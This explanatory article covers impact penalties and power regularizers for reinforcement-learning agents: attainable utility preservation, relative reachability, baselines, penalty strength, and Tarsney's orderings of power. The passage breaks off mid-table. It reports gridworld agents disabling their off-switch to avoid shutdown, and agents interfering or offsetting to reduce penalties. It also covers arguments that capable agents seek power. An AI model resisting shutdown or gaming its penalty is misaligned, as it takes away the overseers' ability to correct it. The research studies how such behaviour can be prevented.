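# Partial orderings of power in impact penalties and power regularizers for AI agents

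## Background: goals, abilities and the penalties placed on changing them

Impact penalties and power regularizers are terms that designers add to an AI agent's objective to discourage it from changing what it, or the people around it, can achieve. An impact penalty lowers the agent's task reward when its actions change these abilities compared with a baseline, usually the outcome of doing nothing. A power regularizer discourages gains in the agent's own power or losses in other people's. Both come from research on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns to maximize a numerical reward.

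A full account of an agent's abilities lists how well it could achieve each goal it might pursue from its current position. One position may be better than another for some goals and worse for others. A partial ordering leaves such pairs unranked and ranks one position above another only when it is better for every goal. But an optimizer needs a single number to subtract as a penalty. The two best-known penalties, attainable utility preservation (AUP) and relative reachability, produce that number by adding up changes in many abilities.

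### Decision processes and attainable utility

Researchers usually model an agent's situation as a Markov decision process:

$$M = \langle S, A, T, R, \gamma \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of states the world can be in and $A$ is the set of actions. The transition function $T$ gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* defines the process as Markov if those probabilities do not depend on earlier states or actions.

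The reward function attaches a number, $R(s,a)$, to taking action $a$ in state $s$. It is the designers' statement of the task. A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a complete plan of behaviour: for every state, it gives the probability of each action. The value function then measures how well a policy does from a given state onward, by adding up the reward the agent can expect and shrinking later rewards by the discount factor $\gamma$:

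$$V^{\pi}_R(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\big]$$

The agent starts in $s_0 = s$ and chooses every action according to $\pi$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, a reward of 0.5 at every step forever is worth $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$. The same stream starting one step later is worth 4.5.

The optimal value, $V^*_R(s) = \max_\pi V^\pi_R(s)$, is the highest expected value that any policy can achieve for the goal $R$ from state $s$ onward. It is also called attainable utility. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) interpret it as the agent's ability to achieve $R$.

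Nothing in the formula requires $R$ to be the agent's actual task. Designers can put in an auxiliary goal, a reward function that serves only to measure what the agent could still achieve. With several auxiliary goals $R_1, \dots, R_n$, each state has an ability vector:

$$\mathbf{v}(s) = \left(V^*_{R_1}(s), \dots, V^*_{R_n}(s)\right)$$

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), the paper that introduced AUP, treats each auxiliary goal as one dimension of a space in which every state has a position. An impact is then a movement through that space.

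### Why designers limit side effects and power

Designers use impact penalties because they usually can't write down exactly what they want. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent whose reward depends on getting from one point to another quickly, with a vase on the shortest path. The reward function does not include the vase, so the agent loses no reward by breaking it but loses time by walking around it. In a large environment, designers have no hope of listing every object that the agent should leave alone.

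*Conservative Agency* describes writing a reward function as a repeated game. The designers supply a reward function, the agent optimizes it, the designers notice a mistake and correct it, and the agent optimizes the new version. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place does little harm, because the next correction fixes the problem. If the robot breaks expensive equipment, however, the correction may not help, because the robot may need that equipment to optimize the correct reward function. Nobody knows yet which reward function is correct, but this kind of damage tends to lower the attainable utility of many goals at once. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a broad set of goals will therefore often preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

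One could forbid irreversible changes outright. Krakovna and colleagues object that an agent under such a rule could never make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. They prefer to subtract a penalty from the reward at every step,

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets how much the deviation costs. At a suitable $\beta$ the penalty exceeds the few seconds saved by walking through the vase and falls short of the large reward for the omelette.

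*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money brings power because it helps with most of them, and a person under physical restraint has little. If power is useful for almost any goal, a capable agent may have reason to acquire it, and to resist being switched off, whatever its task. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) explains how arguments about catastrophic risk use this idea. He finds some truth in it, but also shows that we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that an agent will not necessarily pursue power just because power would help it reach a goal, since agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the rest for one. This seems a fair objection to confident predictions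 of power-seeking, but a weaker one to power regularizers, which a designer might want as insurance even if the chance of power-seeking is modest.

### Losses and gains, the agent's and other people's

The literature often conflates two aims that differ in practice. Penalties on side effects are meant to prevent losses of ability, such as those caused by breaking a vase, while penalties on power-seeking are meant to prevent gains. Relative reachability penalises only losses. AUP penalises both losses and gains, which looks odd at first because an agent getting better at the right task seems harmless.

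Penalising gains as well as losses is meant to discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown. Suppose the designers would switch the agent off if it did nothing. A deactivated agent can achieve almost nothing, so hiding from the designers raises its attainable utility for nearly every goal compared with the baseline, and a penalty on losses alone does not apply. Turner and his co-authors tested this in a gridworld (a small simulated environment made of squares) where an off-switch ended the episode unless the agent disabled it within two steps. Agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while the full AUP agent, a planner penalised for both gains and losses, did not.

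That result comes from one tiny environment and does not show that AUP prevents power-seeking in general. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner treats impact and power-seeking as separate technical problems. He says he offers a way to reduce an agent's impact, but no way to reliably prevent the agent from seeking power.

It also matters whose abilities go into the vector. AUP and relative reachability both measure the agent's own, as Heitzig and Potham point out in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same point about AUP and a related method based on future tasks. The designers chose the agent's abilities because they want to be able to redirect the agent to the correct goal, which it must still be able to achieve. The agent's abilities are also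 easier to compute than anyone else's, but they can fail as a stand-in for human interests.

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) builds on a remark by Amodei and colleagues that side effects matter mainly as a proxy for harm to others, so an agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes. The paper's simulated world has a shared toolshed and a factory with a single key. An agent that carries a tool for its whole shift keeps its own options open but delays everyone else. The paper therefore adds other agents' expected future returns to the acting agent's reward. In one version, those returns count only up to their starting level, so the acting agent loses reward for making others worse off but earns none for making them better off than before.

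Helping one person can also reduce another's influence. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to increase a user's influence over the future and measured what happened to a bystander in the same gridworld. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost influence in 27 to 96 percent of the generated environments. The researchers argue that a reachability measure can miss such losses, because somebody else's actions may keep a state reachable even when the bystander's own choices no longer make a difference.

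The appropriate notion of power may differ between a person and an AI system. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which studies a person taking advice from an AI system, measures the person's power by what they can still secure and the system's by how far it can move the world from the person's default course, so for the system, the capacity to destroy things counts as power. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, use a power regularizer for a different purpose, to limit how much damage one member of a team of artificial agents could do to another's reward.

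### Dominance, and a workshop with three goals

Whichever abilities designers measure, they then have to compare vectors. An ordering is total if it ranks every pair of different things, as ordering by size does for numbers. It is partial if it may leave some pairs unranked. Ancestry, for example, ranks a grandmother before her grandson but leaves two cousins unranked. In both kinds of ordering, if $a$ ranks above $b$ and $b$ above $c$, then $a$ must rank above $c$.

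The natural partial ordering of ability vectors is dominance. A vector $\mathbf{u}$ dominates a vector $\mathbf{v}$ if it is at least as high for every goal and higher for at least one:

$$u_i \geq v_i \text{ for all } i, \quad \text{and} \quad u_j > v_j \text{ for some } j.$$

Two different vectors are incomparable if neither dominates the other. With only one auxiliary goal, one vector always dominates. Adding goals can make a comparable pair incomparable, but an incomparable pair stays incomparable.

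Suppose a workshop robot has to finish a batch of picture frames. Its designers measure its abilities with three auxiliary goals: making furniture, repairing bicycles and packing orders. If the robot does nothing, its attainable utility is 5 for each goal. It could instead work so hastily that it breaks a saw, take the master key that opens every storeroom and machine in the building, or refit the workshop for woodwork by replacing the bicycle stands with benches. Any of these actions might get the frames done sooner.

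| Action | Furniture | Bicycles | Packing | Compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 5 | 5 | (baseline) |
| Break a tool | 3 | 5 | 4 | Loss |
| Take the master key | 8 | 7 | 9 | Gain |
| Refit the workshop | 8 | 2 | 5 | Incomparable |

Breaking the tool is a loss because (5,5,5) dominates (3,5,4). The robot becomes less able to do furniture and packing, while bicycle repair, which needs no saw, is unaffected. Taking the master key is a gain because every entry rises. These vectors cover only the robot's abilities. The staff who can no longer find the key may well have lost some of their own abilities, but a penalty on the robot's vector would reflect that loss, if at all, as an increase in the robot's power.

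Refitting the workshop raises the furniture entry from 5 to 8 and lowers the bicycle entry from 5 to 2, so it is incomparable with doing nothing. Treating the two as tied would contradict the other rankings. Doing nothing dominates breaking the tool, so if refitting were exactly as good as doing nothing, it would also have to rank above breaking the tool. It does not, because the robot can still repair bicycles at 5 with a broken saw but only at 2 in the refitted workshop. Refitting can still be compared with taking the master key, which dominates it, with the same entry for furniture and higher entries for the other two goals.

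An optimizer has to choose among all four actions by comparing their totals. Li and Dennis give an example of this in a one-move game. One action earns a player 3 but lets the opponent take all of it away, while another earns 2 and is safe. If the objective subtracts $\lambda$ times the opponent's power, the totals are $3 - 3\lambda$ and 2, so the safe action has the higher total once $\lambda$ exceeds one third. The calculation works because the opponent's power is a number. Dominance shows that the broken tool lowers power and the master key raises it, but not by how much, and it doesn't show whether the refitted workshop raises or lowers power at all.

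Adding up the entries fills the gap, but it requires a judgement about how much each goal counts, which dominance avoids. The plain sum is 15 for both doing nothing and refitting, so the refit would count as no change, although the robot has lost more than half its ability to repair bicycles. If bicycles count double, the totals become 20 for doing nothing and 17 for refitting, a loss. If furniture counts double instead, they become 20 and 23, a gain. The doubling need not reflect a view about what matters, because multiplying a reward function by two doubles its entry in the vector but leaves the best policy for that goal unchanged. Such changes of scale do not affect dominance, since it compares each goal only with itself.

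A designer who relies on dominance alone must therefore decide separately how to treat the refit. A permissive rule acts only on dominance, so it allows incomparable changes such as the refit. A strict rule blocks or penalises any change that is not clearly harmless for every goal, including both the refit and the broken saw.

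## How attainable utility and reachability penalties arrive at a number

AUP and relative reachability leave no change unranked, because they turn each change into a number before comparing it with any other. Both take the same few steps. Designers choose a baseline and a set of auxiliary goals, then compute how well the agent could achieve each goal from the actual state and from the baseline state. They take the difference for each goal, decide whether gains count as well as losses, and add up the results. Krakovna and colleagues write the general form as

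$$d(s; s') = \sum_x w_x \, f\big(V_x(s') - V_x(s)\big).$$

In this formula, $s$ is the actual state, $s'$ is the baseline state, $V_x$ is the value of a state for goal $x$, and $w_x$ is the weight on that goal. The baseline value comes first in the subtraction, so a positive difference is a loss of ability. Setting $f(z) = \max(z, 0)$ penalizes only losses, while $f(z) = |z|$ penalizes gains and losses equally. The agent's total reward is its task reward minus $d$ times a penalty strength, which the AUP papers write as $\lambda$ instead of $\beta$.

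### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state. This works if only the agent changes the world. Otherwise the agent is also penalized for changes it did not cause, and it may lower its penalty by preventing them. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference and illustrate it with a sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the starting state cannot be restored, so the agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

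The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The customer eats the sushi in that imagined world too, so the agent is no longer penalized for it. But the imagined world and the real one diverge as the agent acts. Suppose a vase is moving towards the end of a belt, where it will fall and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the penalty continues for as long as the real vase is intact. The agent's best plan is to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

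AUP uses a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, given everything the agent has already done. The penalty for doing nothing is therefore always zero. AUP penalizes the agent for an effect once, when the agent causes it, and undoing the effect later doesn't reduce the total penalty.

However, a comparison that looks only one step ahead misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also includes the breakage. The remedy is to simulate the agent doing nothing for several steps, both after the action and from the baseline, and compare the two outcomes. Turner and colleagues show how much this can matter with an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is switched on. If the agent could still disable its off-switch one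 step later, the penalty for disabling it now is only 1. If the comparison is with the agent actually being shut down, the penalty is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 that they used.

Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If an agent driving on a winding road stops acting at almost any moment, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent is then not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but it is hard to define without reference to the task. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) argues that a baseline should represent what happens by default, which need not be safe. The baseline's purpose is to filter out events that the agent does not cause. The paper leaves open how designers should choose it.

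### From many values to one penalty

Relative reachability treats every state of the world as a goal and measures how quickly the agent could get there. The reachability of state $x$ from state $s$ is

$$\rho(s; x) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(s;x)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(s;x)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $s$ to $x$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. The current state has reachability 1. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state three steps away has reachability 0.97, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. If $\gamma_r = 1$, distance stops mattering and reachability is the probability of ever getting there.

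Earlier work on safe exploration used only one of these values, the reachability of the baseline state itself. A penalty of $1 - \rho(s; s')$ is already at its maximum after any irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead averages the losses over all states:

$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\big(\rho(s'; x) - \rho(s; x),\, 0\big).$$

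Each further broken vase puts more states out of reach and raises the penalty.

AUP replaces the states with a list of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which need not include the correct one. It uses action values: $Q_{R_i}(s, a)$ is what the agent could expect for goal $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and pursued that goal as well as possible afterwards. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the penalty is

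$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \big|.$$

AUP then divides this by the agent's total ability if it does nothing:

$$\text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing), \qquad R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)}.$$

Dividing PENALTY by SCALE removes part of the dependence on the arbitrary units of the auxiliary rewards. If the designers double every auxiliary reward, PENALTY and SCALE both double, so their ratio and the agent's behavior stay the same. Doubling only one auxiliary reward still changes the ratio.

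Designers can also scale the penalty relative to that of some mild action. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 post that proposed AUP, used making one paperclip as its unit of impact and gave the agent a budget in those units. The post used every computable utility function as an auxiliary goal, and no real agent could evaluate them all.

Relative reachability is close to a special case of AUP. If AUP has one auxiliary goal per state, with a reward of 1 for reaching that state, attainable utility becomes reachability, at least where the agent cannot return to a state within an episode. The two methods then differ only in their baselines and in how they treat gains. AUP usually takes less computation because it needs only one value function per auxiliary goal, while relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states.

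### The workshop in numbers

The workshop robot can attain 5 for each of its three goals if it does nothing, so SCALE is 15. Treating the ability vectors as the values after each action gives these penalties:

| Action | Furniture | Bicycles | Packing | Absolute change | Losses only | Absolute change ÷ SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break a tool | −2 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Take the master key | +3 | +2 | +4 | 9 | 0 | 0.6 |
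| Refit the workshop | +3 | −3 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0.4 |

The refit, which is incomparable with doing nothing under dominance, receives a penalty of 6 or 3. Both penalties are always positive for incomparable changes, because any such change reduces the ability to achieve at least one goal. In this respect they are closer to a strict rule than to a permissive one, although a large enough task reward can still outweigh the penalty.

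The refit costs something only because the penalty takes differences before adding. The plain sum of the entries, which the refit leaves unchanged, would miss it. In general,

$$\sum_i |\Delta_i| \;\geq\; \Big| \sum_i \Delta_i \Big|,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change for goal $i$. The two sides are equal only when no goal gains while another loses.

Krakovna and colleagues make a related objection to penalising drops in empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent's actions give it over future states. If an agent loses access to one state and gains access to another, its empowerment may stay the same. An agent could replace the sushi on the belt with a vase, which then breaks, without being penalised for destroying it. The objection also seems to apply to Yang and colleagues' use of drops in a person's empowerment as a sign that the person has lost agency. This measure could miss cases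 where someone loses one set of options and gains another of equal size.

An absolute change of 6 could come from a refit, a gain of 2 for every goal, or a loss of 2 for every goal. Absolute change also penalizes the master key more than the refit, even though the key leaves the robot in a position that dominates the refitted workshop. This is deliberate, since AUP measures how much the robot's abilities change, not whether they improve. The losses-only penalty is never higher for a dominant position than for one it dominates, but it is 3 for both the broken saw and the refit, although neither position dominates the other.

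### What the gridworld experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues compared baselines and measures in three gridworlds, averaging over 20 random seeds. Two of the gridworlds were the sushi restaurant and the belt with the vase. In the third, a box stood between the agent and its goal. The shortest path pushed the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer one pushed it to the side, where the agent could still move it. Scores ran from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best possible result.

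With the starting state as baseline, agents with relative reachability and attainable utility penalties took the sushi off the belt and scored 0, worse than the 0.8 scored by an agent with no penalty. With the inaction baseline, agents with a discounted relative reachability penalty put the rescued vase back on the belt and also scored 0. All penalties with the stepwise baseline did well in both the sushi and vase worlds.

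In the box world, the choice of measure mattered more than the choice of baseline. An agent with no penalty scored 0, and so did agents penalised for making the baseline state unreachable. Either way of moving the box is irreversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of it, so both paths receive the maximum unreachability penalty. Relative reachability and attainable utility penalties brought the score close to 1 with every baseline.

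For each penalty in each world, the researchers tried eight values of $\beta$ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that did best on a performance measure that reflected the designers' real preferences and was hidden from the agent. The scores therefore show how well these penalties can work at a well-chosen strength. Someone deploying an agent has no such measure, so they have to guess $\beta$ and may get worse results.

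Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds. In Options, the agent could wedge a crate in a corner on the way to its goal. In Damage, it could bump into a pacing person, and in Correction, it could disable an off-switch. Offset had a vase on a conveyor belt, and in Interference, the agent could stop a pallet moving towards a person. The agent earned 1 for completing its task, and a hidden score deducted 2 if it caused the side effect.

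The auxiliary goals carried no information about any of this. For each trial the researchers drew 30 reward functions at random, each giving every state a number between 0 and 1. One agent, model-free AUP, learned from experience and compared actions only one step ahead. The other AUP agents were planners with a perfect model of the world, which looked nine steps ahead and borrowed the auxiliary values that the model-free agent had learned. Changing one design choice at a time produced these results:

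| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Model-free AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
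| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The agent with no penalty passes Offset and Interference because those worlds test for bad behavior that penalties can cause. An agent passes Correction by leaving the off-switch alone, so the episode ends before it reaches the goal.

The relative reachability agent used the inaction baseline and ignored gains, and the AUP variants with those choices failed the same worlds, so the table does not show that attainable utility is a better measure than reachability. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five worlds with the stepwise baseline and absolute change. None of the worlds gives the agent a chance to get around the penalty by building a second agent to act for it.

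Less predictably, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect in Options. Turner and colleagues argue that if attainable utilities for different goals moved independently, it would have taken an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble avoiding side effects. They conclude that the ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to achieve others.

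*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of both studies, reports that the two groups implemented their comparisons separately and got similar results, with one exception. When the baseline was the starting state, Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the off-switch alone, while Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it.

### Losses only, or gains as well

The result of the off-switch test depends on the function $f$. If the workshop staff are about to switch the robot off, doing nothing leads to (0,0,0), and blocking the switch keeps the robot at (5,5,5). A losses-only penalty for blocking the switch is zero, however high $\lambda$ is, while the absolute change is 15, the largest in the workshop so far.

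Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference between the two penalties in their own version of the test when they used the inaction baseline. They add that this result depends on how the interruption works. It does not hold in another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues.

Penalizing absolute change also discourages the robot from switching itself off when nobody else would have done so, since that would be a large loss. *Towards a New Impact Measure* presents this as respecting the expected status quo, meaning that the agent should accept a shutdown that is coming anyway and otherwise stay on.

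A penalty that counts gains penalises improvements as much as damage. If the saw is already broken, the robot can attain (3,5,4) by doing nothing and (5,5,5) by repairing it. The absolute change is 3, the same as for breaking it. After scaling, the penalty is larger for the repair (0.25) than for the breakage (0.2), because SCALE is now only 12. A losses-only penalty would be zero for the repair. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising gains can get in the way of desirable change.

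Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on what the penalty is for. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) describes a game in which the agent learns its true objective only after a delay. Until then, it should keep its ability to carry out a wide range of plausible objectives. This is a good reason to average over many goals and to penalise losses, but apparently not to penalise gains, because an agent that had become better at everything would do better once it learned its objective. The case for penalising gains is that they could reduce people's ability to correct the agent, which the agent's own ability vector reflects only indirectly.

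Some later work again penalizes only losses. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline and averages the negative changes across several value functions, on the grounds that only harmful effects deserve a penalty. This is reasonable for an agent meant to avoid damage, but it doesn't discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch.

### SafeLife and a single auxiliary goal

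The gridworlds had at most dozens of states. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. The agent earned reward for building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones. Fragile green patterns, which the task reward ignored, stood in its way. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

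Random reward functions over billions of states would be too hard to learn, so the researchers used a single auxiliary reward derived from the game screens. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each game screen from this period into one number, which served as the reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to predict attainable utility for this reward, and 3.9 million steps learning its task with the AUP penalty, which had no SCALE term.

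In the easiest building task, AUP caused 27.8 percent of the side effects caused by a standard agent trained with the same algorithm, and it earned more reward. In a version with more green cells, it caused 63 percent and earned less reward. It did best in the hardest task, where new living cells appeared at random, with 39 percent of the standard agent's side effects and 111 percent of its reward. When the task was to remove red cells, AUP prevented only a quarter of the side effects.

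The researchers also tried a cruder penalty on any difference between the current grid and the starting grid. This caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the tasks where the green cells stayed still by themselves, but earned less reward. In the task with randomly appearing cells, the agent usually earned nothing and wandered around erratically. AUP is more flexible because it charges little for changes that the agent can quickly reverse. If the agent can get from each of two states to the other within $k$ steps, and auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, the attainable utility of any goal differs between them by at most

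$$\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}.$$

At SafeLife's discount factor of 0.97, a change that the agent can undo in three steps alters attainable utility by at most 2.9, out of a possible 33.3. The agent could therefore move crates out of the way and put them back later for only a small penalty.

These are good results for a penalty that contained no information about green cells, though the main comparison tested agents on the levels they had trained on. Turner and colleagues suspect that one goal was enough because destroying patterns lowers attainable utility for almost any goal picked at random. They could not explain why using four or eight auxiliary goals made the side effects worse. Turner's blog post about the study, also titled *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, lists why one goal was enough as an open question, since the much smaller Options gridworld had needed about five.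 The post also reports large differences between sets of levels and expresses some pessimism about applying impact penalties directly to artificial general intelligence.

With a single auxiliary goal, no change is incomparable, so SafeLife offers no evidence on how a penalty handles trade-offs between goals. A single goal can also miss a change. If the workshop's only auxiliary goal were packing orders, the penalty would be 1 for breaking the tool and 4 for taking the key. The refit would have a penalty of 0, because the robot packs just as well among benches as among bicycle stands. If the only goal were bicycle repair, the penalty would be 3 for the refit and 0 for breaking the saw. If the correlation explanation is right, one goal works where most side effects are losses for every goal, as when an agent shatters a green pattern, but it would work less well for an agent that converts resources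 from one use to another.

### Setting the penalty strength

The penalty only affects behaviour through $\lambda$. Suppose each of the workshop robot's three shortcuts adds 0.3 to its task reward. Under AUP, a shortcut is worth taking if

$$\lambda < \frac{0.3}{\text{PENALTY}/\text{SCALE}},$$

which gives limits of 0.5 for the master key, 0.75 for the refit and 1.5 for the broken saw. At $\lambda = 0.67$, the value in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the robot leaves the key alone and would still gain by refitting the workshop, but it gains most by breaking the saw. Only above 1.5 does it refuse all three. By then it may also refuse useful work, since even careful carpentry uses up wood that other goals might need. If a necessary action has a lower limit than a harmful one, no value of $\lambda$ permits the first and prevents the second.

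The gridworld agents faced this trade-off. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so no auxiliary goal could earn reward afterwards. PENALTY therefore equalled SCALE, and the total reward for finishing was $1 - \lambda$. Agents with $\lambda$ above 1 never finished, while those with too small a $\lambda$ caused side effects. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough. They loosely interpret $\lambda$ as the designers' belief about how badly the task may be misspecified.

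The SafeLife study did the opposite, raising $\lambda$ steadily from 0.001 to 0.1 during training. An agent that faces a heavy penalty before it has learned its task tends to learn to do nothing. Even with the gradual increase, agents stopped moving entirely when the final value was high enough. Starting low suits training better than deployment, where an agent may cause serious damage before it has learned to avoid it.

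*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) lists the choice of baseline, deviation measure and penalty strength as three practical difficulties. These choices interact because changing the baseline or the set of auxiliary goals changes the size of the penalties, so a value of $\lambda$ that worked before may be too weak or too strong.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply the AUP sum to language-model agents and adjust $\lambda$ as the agent works to keep its rate of violations near a target the designers set. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses AUP as one term in a priority ordering and extends it to agents that observe only part of their surroundings. Its agent cannot choose to do nothing, and inaction is used only as the penalty's point of comparison.

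## Which comparisons of power hold whatever the goal

Dominance compares ability vectors only on the goals that designers included. With three auxiliary goals, the workshop robot gains power by taking the master key. Adding a fourth goal, such as leaving every key on its hook, could change that result, because the robot could achieve this goal better without the key. A comparison holds whatever the goal only if no goal that anyone could add would change it. Tarsney works out which comparisons meet this condition and proves that no complete ranking does.

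### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney models the agent's situation as a decision tree whose forks are either choices for the agent or chance events with known probabilities. Every path ends in one of a finite set of at least three outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent does at every choice it might face, so it determines the probability of each outcome. A lottery is a list of these probabilities, and an agent's power in position $A$ is the set $\mathcal{L}(A)$ of all lotteries it can bring about from there.

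Suppose the workshop will finish either a chair, a bicycle or a parcel today. Each lottery over the three items is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty of one item. A dismantled robot has no influence over the result, so the only lottery it can achieve is a single point. A robot that could produce any item for certain can achieve every point in the triangle. In most positions, the robot can achieve more than one point but not the whole triangle.

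A goal is a utility function $u$, which gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1. The agent values a position by the best lottery it offers:

$$u(A) = \max_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}(A)} \sum_{o} \ell(o)\, u(o).$$

This is attainable utility again, except that the reward arrives only at the end.

The simplest of Tarsney's four relations is inclusion. $A$ gives more power than $B$ if it offers every lottery that $B$ offers and at least one other. This amounts to dominance with every possible goal in the vector. If $A$ offers everything that $B$ does, no goal can be worse off in $A$. If $B$ offers a lottery that $A$ lacks, a straight line separates that lottery from $A$'s region, and the direction across the line gives a goal for which $B$ is better. Therefore

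$$\mathcal{L}(B) \subseteq \mathcal{L}(A) \iff u(A) \geq u(B) \text{ for every } u.$$

Interiority is a stricter condition that requires all of $B$'s lotteries to lie inside $A$'s region and off its edge. The agent can then start from the best lottery in $B$ and, while staying within $A$, shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. $A$ is therefore strictly better for every goal except complete indifference among outcomes. Money, energy and computing power come close to giving this advantage.

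The other two relations apply the same tests after renaming the outcomes. Suppose $A$ lets the robot choose between a chair and a parcel, while $B$ produces a bicycle for certain. $A$ does not include $B$, because no strategy in $A$ produces a bicycle. But if "bicycle" and "chair" swap names, $B$'s only lottery becomes one of $A$'s. Tarsney allows this because someone who knows nothing about an agent's goal has no reason to care which outcomes the agent controls, only how many and how well.

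### What an agent with an unknown goal would choose

Tarsney tests each relation on an agent with a random goal. The agent's utility function is drawn from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution treats all outcomes alike, so swapping their utilities doesn't change how likely a utility function is. It gives some probability to every region of possible utility functions, however small, and zero probability to complete indifference between outcomes. A result counts only if it holds for every such distribution.

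| Relation | $A$ ranks above $B$ if | Choice of an agent with a random goal |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | $A$ offers all of $B$'s lotteries and more | More likely to choose $A$ |
| Interiority | $B$'s lotteries lie strictly inside $A$'s region | Certain to choose $A$ |
| Renamed inclusion | Inclusion holds after renaming outcomes | At least as likely to choose $A$, if the renaming only swaps pairs |
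| Renamed interiority | Interiority holds after renaming outcomes | More likely to choose $A$, if the renaming only swaps pairs |

Under inclusion the agent may still choose $B$, because its favourite lottery may be available in both positions, and then it picks at random. Renamed inclusion guarantees even less. Suppose $B$ yields a chair with probability 1/2, a bicycle with 1/3 and a parcel with 1/6. In $A$ the agent can choose between two lotteries, whose chances in the same order are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping chairs and bicycles turns $B$'s lottery into the first of these, and $A$ also offers the second. But all agents that prefer chairs to bicycles choose $B$ and all those with the opposite preference choose $A$, so each position attracts half of them.

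Tarsney states the two renaming results without the condition about pairs, but they fail without it. Consider three options that each fix the chances of the items:

| Option | Chair | Bicycle | Parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 |
| Y | 3/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 |
| Z | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 |

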